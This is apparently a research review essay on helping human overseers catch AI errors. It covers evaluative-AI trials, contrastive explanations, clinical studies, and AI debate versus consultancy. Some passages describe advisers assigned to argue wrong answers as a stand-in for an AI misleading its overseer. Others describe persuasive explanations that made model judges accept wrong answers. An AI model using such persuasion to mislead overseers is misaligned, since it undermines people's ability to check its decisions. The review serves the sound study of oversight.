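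The trial would be more informative if Le and colleagues had reported over-reliance separately for the three wrong answers the model was confident about and the three it was unsure about. Evidence for all options may have helped mainly when the model was unsure, by showing that two price bands were nearly tied. If so, a designer might get much the same benefit by showing the model's probability for each band, which takes less time to read than 18 bars.

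### The income trial

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea on 375 people in Germany. Each participant read descriptions of four real people, with 20 characteristics such as age, education and working hours, and estimated the probability that each person's net income was above the median. The AI help came from a simple logistic regression, which correctly classified 15 of the 20 people described in the study.

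Participants worked under one of five conditions. The evidence was SHAP values, shown as bars. People in a pretest had not understood the bars well, so the language model GPT-4o also described the values in text.

| | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
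| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz treated the last condition as evaluative AI. Participants had one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against, and saw nothing from the AI until they clicked. Their average score was the worst of the five groups, and not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. But the differences among the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), so the trial provides no good evidence that the buttons did harm.

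The income trial's result also doesn't show that the five conditions were equally good. Kornowicz planned the trial to detect a medium-sized effect, meaning 0.25 on a scale that compares differences between groups with differences between people. The differences in Brier scores in the house-price trial come to about 0.18 on that scale. The income trial could easily have missed an effect of that size, and its scores were also noisier because each person's score came from only four cases.

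In the on-request group, 63% opened both kinds of evidence for all four people. Most participants who opened both did so within a few seconds. The other 37% skipped at least some of the evidence, even though accurate answers could earn them up to £6 on top of the basic £3. An overseer who is paid the same regardless of accuracy might skip more.

When participants described how they decided, those without help named 3.1 characteristics on average, and those with evidence on request named 1.6. Kornowicz suspects that people left some of the thinking to the AI. This is a problem for the theory behind evaluative AI, which is supposed to support people's own reasoning. The measure is crude, though, because someone who wrote "I compared the arguments" could have considered many characteristics without listing them.

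The comparison most relevant to an overseer is between a recommendation alone and one with evidence for and against. With the evidence, people took 16 seconds longer per case, and their average score was 0.201 instead of 0.173. The difference in scores might be due to chance, but there is no sign that the evidence helped.

### Comparing the two designs

The trials differed in almost every respect:

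| | House-price trial | Income trial |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Features per case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per person | 12 | 4 |
| Model's error rate | 50% | 25% |
| Type of score | Weight of evidence | SHAP |
| Presentation | Bars | Bars and text |
| Evidence visible at first | The list for "low" | None in the on-request group |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |
| Recommendation with no evidence | No | Yes |
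| Bonus | £2 for at least nine correct answers | Up to £6, depending on accuracy |
| Measured agreement with wrong answers | Yes | No |

The models' error rates alone could explain much of the disagreement between the two trials. In the house-price trial, people would have made as many mistakes with the recommendation as with the evidence for all options if the model had been wrong about 24% of the time. The income model was wrong 25% of the time, so if people had behaved the same way in both trials, we would expect almost no difference between the two formats in the income trial.

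The number of possible answers also affects whether comparing lists of evidence helps. When there are only two, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so a single list covers both. People in the house-price trial benefited from comparing lists for three price bands. The income trial had only two possible answers, so it couldn't have produced that benefit.

The income trial was also a weak test of whether participants could catch the model's errors. Each participant saw four people from the group of 20, and the model was wrong about five of the 20, so participants saw one wrong answer on average, and about 28% would have seen none. The Brier score therefore mostly measures how well people did when the model was right.

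Evidence on request had the worst average score in the income trial, while the same evidence did better when it was always visible. Kornowicz points out that the house-price tool showed the list for "low" by default, which could have anchored people on that answer. The default also meant that everyone saw some evidence without asking for it, so the house-price trial provides little evidence about tools that show nothing until people click.

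### Newer trials

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tried a third kind of task. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words. The AI's answers, which GPT-4 had produced in advance, were right 70% of the time. One group had no help, and another explored evidence without a recommendation. The other three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternative interpretations.

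This time, evidence without a recommendation did not improve the Brier score, and sensitivity (how well people told sets with the theme from sets without it) did not differ significantly. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per set, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation.

The groups did differ in their criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before they said the theme was present. Compared with the group without help, the criterion was significantly lower in all three groups with a recommendation, by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the tool for exploring alternatives. In the group that had help but no recommendation, the difference was 0.09 and not significant. Letting people explore alternatives therefore didn't cancel the recommendation's effect, which is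 discouraging for an overseer who has to see the AI's decision.

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" and compare it to a forensic analyst becoming too ready to declare a match. But people without help were very reluctant to say that the theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16, where zero is neutral. Recommendations moved people closer to neutral, and whether that is bad depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The criterion measures how reluctant people are to say that the theme is present, so it doesn't measure how readily they would reject a wrong recommendation.

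Benk and Miller also report that experts were as susceptible to the shift as novices. Their participants were all lay people who differed in how much they knew about this kind of puzzle, so the finding may not apply to professionals.

A larger trial had results closer to those of the house-price trial. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts on an imitation social media site and choose the provision of German criminal law that each post violated. One group had no AI help, a second saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, none preselected.

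Each person's feed contained ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. For people with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. Its wrong answer was a provision that was similar to the correct one, too broad, or unrelated to the post. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for several provisions chose the correct one more often than people who saw a single suggestion. Their wrong choices were also legally closer to the right answer, especially when the AI's mistake was a similar or overly broad provision.

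The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was right, but it didn't improve the reasons people wrote for their reports and sometimes made those reasons worse. The reasons matter because EU law requires such reports to explain why the content is illegal.

The comparison wasn't quite even. A wrong suggestion was highlighted on the screen, while a mistake in the other version could affect only the arguments, where it was one point among several. This is a real advantage of the design, but again it comes partly from not recommending anything. A platform employee reviewing decisions that an AI has already made would not have that advantage.

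### Comparing the AI's answer with a likely mistake

A designer who wants to keep the recommendation could explain why it is better than the answer the user probably has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

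A second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicted what people were likely to choose. Participants did five cases on their own, then 14 with help, then five more on their own. After adjusting for how well they did at the start, people who had seen these contrastive explanations got 47% of the last five cases right, compared with 39% for people whose explanations covered only the AI's choice and 32% for people who never had help.

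The contrastive explanations didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. People followed 58% of its wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. Asking people to choose first, and then explaining why the AI's choice was better, didn't help either, as they still followed 59% of its wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people across all the groups with AI help got only 14% of the cases right, compared with 29% of the same kind of cases for people without help.

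Buçinca and colleagues think this happened because, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the display compared it with an even worse answer, which made the suggestion look good. In an overseer's display, the named alternative would often be wrong too, since nobody knows the right answer in advance. Even a contrastive explanation that mentions a point in the alternative's favour can steer people towards a mistake.

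The gain in skill could matter more for oversight in the long run, because a more skilled person is more likely to notice wrong answers. But the final test came directly after the practice, and nobody checked whether the improvement lasted. People who like to consider opposing views learned more from the contrastive explanations, getting 52% right on the final test compared with 42% for others.

### Doctors and other clinicians

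Nearly all these participants were lay people, although Miller had experts in mind. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment with professionals, reported in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. They asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff to decide under time pressure whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Participants handled some cases with no AI, some with an AI summary of the patient's information, and some with both the summary and an AI recommendation.

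Participants made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. Their accuracy with the summary alone was not significantly different from their accuracy with no AI, nor significantly worse than with both the summary and recommendation. The summary organised the patient's information but didn't list evidence for and against each treatment, so the experiment tests evaluative AI only indirectly.

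The timing of the recommendation may have helped, because it appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed an opinion. Some used it to check their decision. An overseer who sees the AI's decision first can't use it to check an opinion they have already formed. Participants were sharply divided over the recommendations, and while some welcomed the check, others worried that it would bias them.

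Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) asked eight physicians to rate three kinds of explanation for ten patients who had lost consciousness. The possible diagnoses were an epileptic seizure, fainting and a psychogenic seizure. The first kind of explanation listed two features that supported the diagnosis, the second listed the features that would have to be different for each of the other diagnoses, and the third gave reasons for ruling the others out.

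The physicians found the simple supporting reasons the clearest and most plausible. But when they explained the diagnoses themselves, they often ruled out the alternatives, an approach they had rated poorly when the AI used it. In interviews, they said they lacked information about how reliable the explanations and predictions were. They also found it odd that simple and ambiguous cases got the same types of explanation.

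Their ratings can't show which explanation would help them catch mistakes, because all eight physicians had made the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases before they saw any explanation. Liedeker and colleagues had also edited the supporting reasons, replacing the model's most influential features with less influential ones when medical experts considered only the latter relevant to the diagnosis. This makes an explanation more plausible, but it removes odd reasons that could warn a doctor that the model is wrong.

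A hospital in Norway tried an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the developers for 18 months while three clinicians tried the system on nine infants. The clinicians wanted to see what the system had detected so that they could compare it with their own assessment, whereas the developers had expected them to want technical explanations.

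The developers gave the clinicians a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second part of the video. High points suggested cerebral palsy and low points suggested its absence, so the graph worked somewhat like a heat map that also shows direction. The clinicians could replay any part and judge it for themselves. For the third infant, they went straight to the last 30 seconds, where the estimated risk was highest, and noticed a clenched fist. They knew that a clenched fist without other signs is usually a coincidence, so they could discount it.

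The system and the clinicians clearly disagreed about only one infant, the eighth. The clinicians had judged the risk to be low before they saw the system's estimate of 76%. One of them wondered what she had missed, so she watched the video again and did a formal assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. Clinicians can usually make a confident diagnosis only when a child is between one and two years old, so it isn't clear from this disagreement whether the graph helped them notice a mistake or led them to look for a problem that wasn't there.

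## Arguments for both sides written by language models

The bars in the house-price trial came from a formula, but a language model can write out the case for each answer in ordinary sentences. It can do this even for questions that no fixed list of features covers, such as whether a contract is valid. In the test closest to an overseer's situation, people who read arguments for both answers did better on questions the model had got wrong, but were not significantly more accurate overall. Debates between two models have produced clearer gains. However, the experiments compared debate with an adviser whose answers were wrong half the time, and a more accurate adviser would be much harder to beat.

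### What changes when the evidence is prose

Readers must decide for themselves how much weight to give each sentence, because "the streaks at the edge are a worrying sign" and "the pigment network looks reassuringly typical" can't be added together the way bars of +9 and −6 decibans can. Developers can check numerical weights against confirmed cases, but they can't check these phrases that way because "worrying" has no fixed value.

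A writer also chooses what to mention. The skin tool checks every image for the same features, whether or not they favour the diagnosis. A language model asked to argue for "mole" can describe only the two features that favour a mole, which would mislead the clinician even if every sentence were true.

Asking the model to argue the other side too brings back the missing features, but it can create false balance, where two cases seem about equally strong because they get equal space. Suppose the evidence for a mole has a combined likelihood ratio of 50 and the evidence for a melanoma has a ratio of 2. A bar chart would show these as 17 decibans against 3, but in prose each gets an 80-word paragraph. If the prior odds of a mole are 4 to 1, the correct probability of a mole is 99%. A clinician who thinks the two paragraphs cancel out will stay at 80%, and may order a biopsy that the evidence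 doesn't justify.

If a model writes an argument against every decision, the existence of an argument is no evidence that the decision is wrong. The model would write a case for melanoma whether the patch was a melanoma or a freckle, so the likelihood ratio of "there is a case for melanoma" is 1. Only the quality of the case is informative, and that is what a lay reader finds hardest to judge.

Even an ordinary explanation can make a wrong answer look right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. The answer came either alone or with an explanation supporting it:

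| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1 points |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 17.1 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 16.9 points |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 17.3 points |

The explanations made the judges readier to accept any answer, with no clear change in their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations written to persuade, using 41 different techniques, worked no better than plain ones. Generic text with no details of the case made the judges slightly less ready to accept answers, so they were responding to the claims about the image. The explanations had a much larger effect on open models than on commercial ones, two of which resisted it. The judges were all models, and people may react differently, but overseers should worry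 that an explanation supporting only one answer can make them readier to accept it without helping them tell whether it is right.

### Four ways to present the arguments

Experiments with written arguments use four main set-ups:

| Set-up | What the person reads | Who picks the side |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | The model's answer and its reasons | The model |
| Arguments for both answers | One argument for each answer, with no replies | Nobody, as both sides appear |
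| Debate | Arguments for each answer, then replies over several rounds | Nobody, as both sides appear |
| Consultancy | One adviser's arguments for one answer, often with a chance to ask questions | The experimenter, usually at random |

Debate differs from a pair of separate arguments because each side can attack the other's argument. If the case for "mole" leaves out the streaks, the opponent can point this out. People who proposed debate as a way to supervise AI hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

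In a typical consultancy experiment, the overseer sees a one-sided explanation from an adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A deployed model instead argues for the answer it selected as correct. Researchers call this open consultancy, and it is much closer to what most overseers face.

### Arguments for both answers when the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested arguments for both answers on people who could also find out which answer the model favoured. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was GPT-3.5 according to the method section, but GPT-4 according to the introduction to the experiment. It was right on exactly three of each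 person's four questions, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

Participants first gave a probability for each answer. Half of them then read an argument the model had written for each answer, with a warning that at least one of the arguments must contain a problem. Everyone could question the model as much as they liked, and could press a button to ask it the original question directly. They then gave their final probabilities.

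| | Without the two arguments | With the two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 69% | 73% |
| Average effective likelihood ratio for the model's answer | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The effective ratios, calculated from the average change in log odds, measure how far people moved towards the model's answer. The model alone scored 75%, about the same as people with the arguments and significantly better than people without them. But the planned tests found no significant overall advantage for the group with arguments.

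Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong (37.5%), compared with about 82% of the questions that it got right. On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read the arguments did significantly better than the other group (p < .001).

Recchia and colleagues chart the split for each group without giving the figures, but they can be roughly reconstructed from the other results. If each group had 96 people, a difference that significant requires roughly 48 correct answers (50%) with the arguments and 24 (25%) without. The overall scores then imply that people got about 81% of the remaining questions right with the arguments and 84% without. On these estimates, the arguments improved discrimination considerably, cutting over-reliance from 75% to 50% while raising under-reliance by only three points.

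There are reasons to be cautious about this gain. The comparison was not planned in advance, and each person saw only one question that the model got wrong. A planned test found that the arguments had no significant effect on the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. The arguments also made people follow the model less in general, which is partly a change in their criterion.

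The model itself also contributed to some of this success. In 20 of the 72 cases, it supported the correct answer during the conversation, although it had answered incorrectly when researchers tested it beforehand. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from information in its responses, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a model that is wrong but consistent.

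The effective ratios suggest that giving each side equal space did not create false balance by making the typical person discount the model too much. A model that is right on 75% of questions with two possible answers justifies a likelihood ratio of 3. People without the arguments gave its answer too much weight, with an effective ratio of 5.0, while people with them gave it almost exactly the right weight on average, at 2.9.

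Yet the Brier score was significantly worse with the arguments. (Both scores look high, probably because the formula here runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.) Recchia and colleagues explain that people without the arguments scored better because they were more confident in a model that was usually right. Some people may also have discounted the model heavily on questions where it had a strong case, which the average ratio would not show. The worse Brier score is the closest thing to evidence of false balance in these experiments, but the group that saw the arguments also did better on the model's mistakes.

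### Research after seeing the answer

The second experiment did not use arguments for both sides. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

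The list didn't help. People with it answered 73% of the questions correctly and people without it 74%, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert.

After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the second wave didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer can rest on several true claims, and someone who confirms some of them may feel they have confirmed the answer.

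Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is very small, but the pattern suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers moved nearly everyone's score towards GPT-4's own accuracy. This helps weak researchers but lowers the scores of strong ones, the people an organisation would want as overseers.

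### The model's two likeliest answers

Another option is to show people the answers the model rates most likely. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the questions about which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. The questions ranged from science problems to spotting deception. People saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

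On 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's 37.7% alone. They gained 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. About two thirds of the overall gain came from questions the model got right, even though it got more than 60% of the questions wrong.

People tended to settle on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so the order in effect served as a recommendation. A designer could randomise the order, but this would also hide which answer the model had given a higher probability.

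The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether a second argument helps people catch mistakes, but the experiments differ in important ways. Recchia and colleagues used questions with only two possible answers, so one of the two arguments always supported the correct answer. On many of the questions that Xu and colleagues used, both suggestions could be wrong. Many participants in Recchia's experiment also found the model's mistakes by questioning it, which Xu's participants couldn't do.

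To measure how much people's answers could improve on the model's, Xu and colleagues also compared the model with the majority answer of unassisted people on a wider set of questions. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between the two would have added only about nine points to the model's score. The participants were lay people, and experts would probably add more.

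### Debate compared with an assigned adviser

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as how well cloth masks filter particles. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. They judged each claim before and after three rounds of reading and questioning either two debaters or one consultant. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and could cite scientific sources.

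| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% correct | 70.1% correct |
| Consultancy | 61.4% correct | 60.0% correct |

The ten-point difference after the discussions was statistically significant. People were also better calibrated after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancies. Most of the advantage came from people with mainstream views, who scored 71% after debates and 56% after consultancies. Consultants talked them out of correct answers in 22.9% of sessions, and debaters did so in 8.6%. Sceptics scored 69% after debates and 64% after consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

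*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in a newer experiment. The experiment used scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person judged one pair of statements before and after reading a debate or talking to a consultant. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debater and consultant.

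Accuracy rose significantly after debates, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies. These percentages are consistent with correct answers going from 38 to 53 in a debate group of 92 people, and from 41 to 39 in a consultancy group of 80. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. With groups of this size, the difference between the final scores alone would not be significant.

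A score of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An overseer could do better by acting only on confident judgments. Among all the people who read debates, including some who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. The overseer could pass the other cases to someone else, although only about a quarter of judgments reached a confidence of 85.

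Debate may help mainly when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't. Carro and colleagues note that short debates failed to improve accuracy in early experiments on reading comprehension, but debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Their own debaters had no such text, but they argued about obscure topics. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment had scientific sources to cite. A clinician can already see the photograph that two debaters would argue about, so debate might help clinicians less.

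### Why the adviser's error rate matters

Consultancy did badly in both experiments, but this is weak evidence that one-sided explanations are useless. Each consultant argued for an answer that the researchers had assigned, and about half of those answers were wrong. When there are only two answers to choose from, that record is no better than chance, and no hospital would buy a classifier that performed so poorly.

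Rahman and colleagues report that people were right about 84% of the time after talking to a consultant who argued for the correct answer. After talking to one who argued for the wrong answer, they were right about 37% of the time, so they agreed with about 63% of the wrong advice.

These figures are very close to those from the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which people agreed with about 82% of the model's correct answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. People seem to have relied on the two advisers about equally. The final scores differed (60% versus 71%) mostly because one adviser was wrong half the time and the other a quarter of the time.

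If people kept agreeing with 84% of correct advice and 63% of wrong advice, a better adviser would soon catch up with debate:

| Share of the adviser's answers that are right | Correct with the adviser | Correct with debate | Correct if people accept every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% | 50% |
| 75% | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% | 90% |

The two methods do equally well when the adviser is right about 70% of the time. This calculation assumes that debates are equally informative whether or not the model knows the right answer. That assumption favors debate, because a model that is mistaken about a claim will probably argue badly for the truth. Like the similar calculation for the house-price trial, this one also assumes that people's trust doesn't depend on the error rate.

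Debate can help overseers catch more of an AI's errors even when it lowers their overall accuracy. In the COVID-19 experiment, people agreed with 70% of the correct positions and 30% of the wrong ones after debates, a gap of 40 points, compared with 21 points for consultancy. At these rates, if the AI is right 90% of the time, an overseer using debate would miss about three errors in 100 decisions and reject 27 correct decisions. An overseer using consultancy would miss about six errors and reject 14 or 15 correct decisions. Debate would therefore do less damage if missing an error is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a correct decision, as it easily could be in melanoma screening.

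Assigning the adviser's side at random gives researchers as many wrong cases as right ones and shows what might happen if an AI system tried to mislead its overseer. But it can't show whether debate works better than the ordinary explanations of a model that is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people supervising a modern model did better with debate, or any similar method, than with that model's own answer and reasons. They mention an experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which weaker language models served as judges. Debate helped the judges when the model they were overseeing was wrong and hurt them when it was right, with no consistent advantage overall.

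### Fact-checking with explanations and evidence

Fact-checkers do a version of the overseer's task when they decide whether to publish an AI's verdict that a claim is true or false. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared language-model explanations with search results in an experiment with 80 people. People who read the explanations worked faster than those who read search results and were about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

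Si and colleagues then had the model explain both why each claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance, but people were still not significantly more accurate than with search results. Showing a model's explanation together with the search results was no better than showing the results alone. The law and medicine questions showed a similar pattern, where a second argument made people less likely to accept a wrong answer but produced no clear overall gain.

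Search results hold up so well partly because they come from outside the model. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. Participants had easy access to outside evidence: they could open two documents that the AI had used. They then chose either to use its verdict or to do more research.

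All three groups saw the AI's verdict and a percentage for how certain it was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. A second also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed passages that made the AI more sure of its verdict and passages that made it less sure. This was the closest of the three displays to a list of evidence for and against. The third group saw no explanation.

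| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

The differences among the three groups were not significant. Some people found the explanations of uncertainty confusing or contradictory. One explanation, for the claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build, cited three short phrases from a single document. The first phrase made the AI more certain that the claim was false, and the other two made it less certain, apparently because their wording resembled the claim's. A person would have to read the document to weigh these phrases sensibly.

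About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies people opened links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues attribute the difference to putting the documents on the same screen. But 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. The explanations replaced some of the reading, which did no visible harm in the experiment but could matter when an explanation misrepresents its source.

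Every group had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped. The over-reliance of about 36% is also hard to compare with the 62.5% on the law and medicine questions. Participants could choose "Do more research" without penalty and without knowing what was wrong with the verdict. A busy fact-checker would probably choose it less often.

### Contrary evidence inside an explanation

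A model's explanation might contain an unintended warning sign. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to sort texts into categories and explain each choice. Patil also trained simple classifiers on the same kinds of text and used them to find the words in each text that counted most strongly for and against a category. Patil then counted how many of those words appeared in the language model's explanation.

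| Texts | Supporting words mentioned, correct answers | Supporting words mentioned, wrong answers | Contradicting words mentioned, correct answers | Contradicting words mentioned, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia-style descriptions | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

Explanations of wrong answers mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. Patil calls this the support-contra asymmetry and found it with two kinds of simple classifier. The asymmetry suggests an overseer could treat a lot of contrary evidence in an explanation as a sign of a possible mistake.

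Even at face value, the sign is weak. In the news articles, the model mentioned a given contradicting word about 1.6 times as often when it was wrong. The model was wrong on about 15% of these articles, so one such word would raise the probability of a mistake to only about 22%. Several such words would be stronger evidence if they were independent. An overseer would also need the simple classifier to identify the contradicting words.

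A bigger problem is that the paper is inconsistent about which answer the words count against. In places it seems to be the language model's answer, but the description of the method says it is the simple classifier's. A news story about a football club selling shares belongs under "Business", but the language model might file it under "Sports". If the model's explanation mentions the shares, it contains evidence against the model's answer, and an alert overseer might notice.

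Now suppose that the simple classifier correctly chose "Business" and that the words count against this answer. The contradicting words are then "club" and "football", and an explanation full of them is a case for "Sports" with no hint of doubt, which a reader would find entirely convincing. The useful warning is that the two systems disagree, and a designer could show that to an overseer without any explanation.
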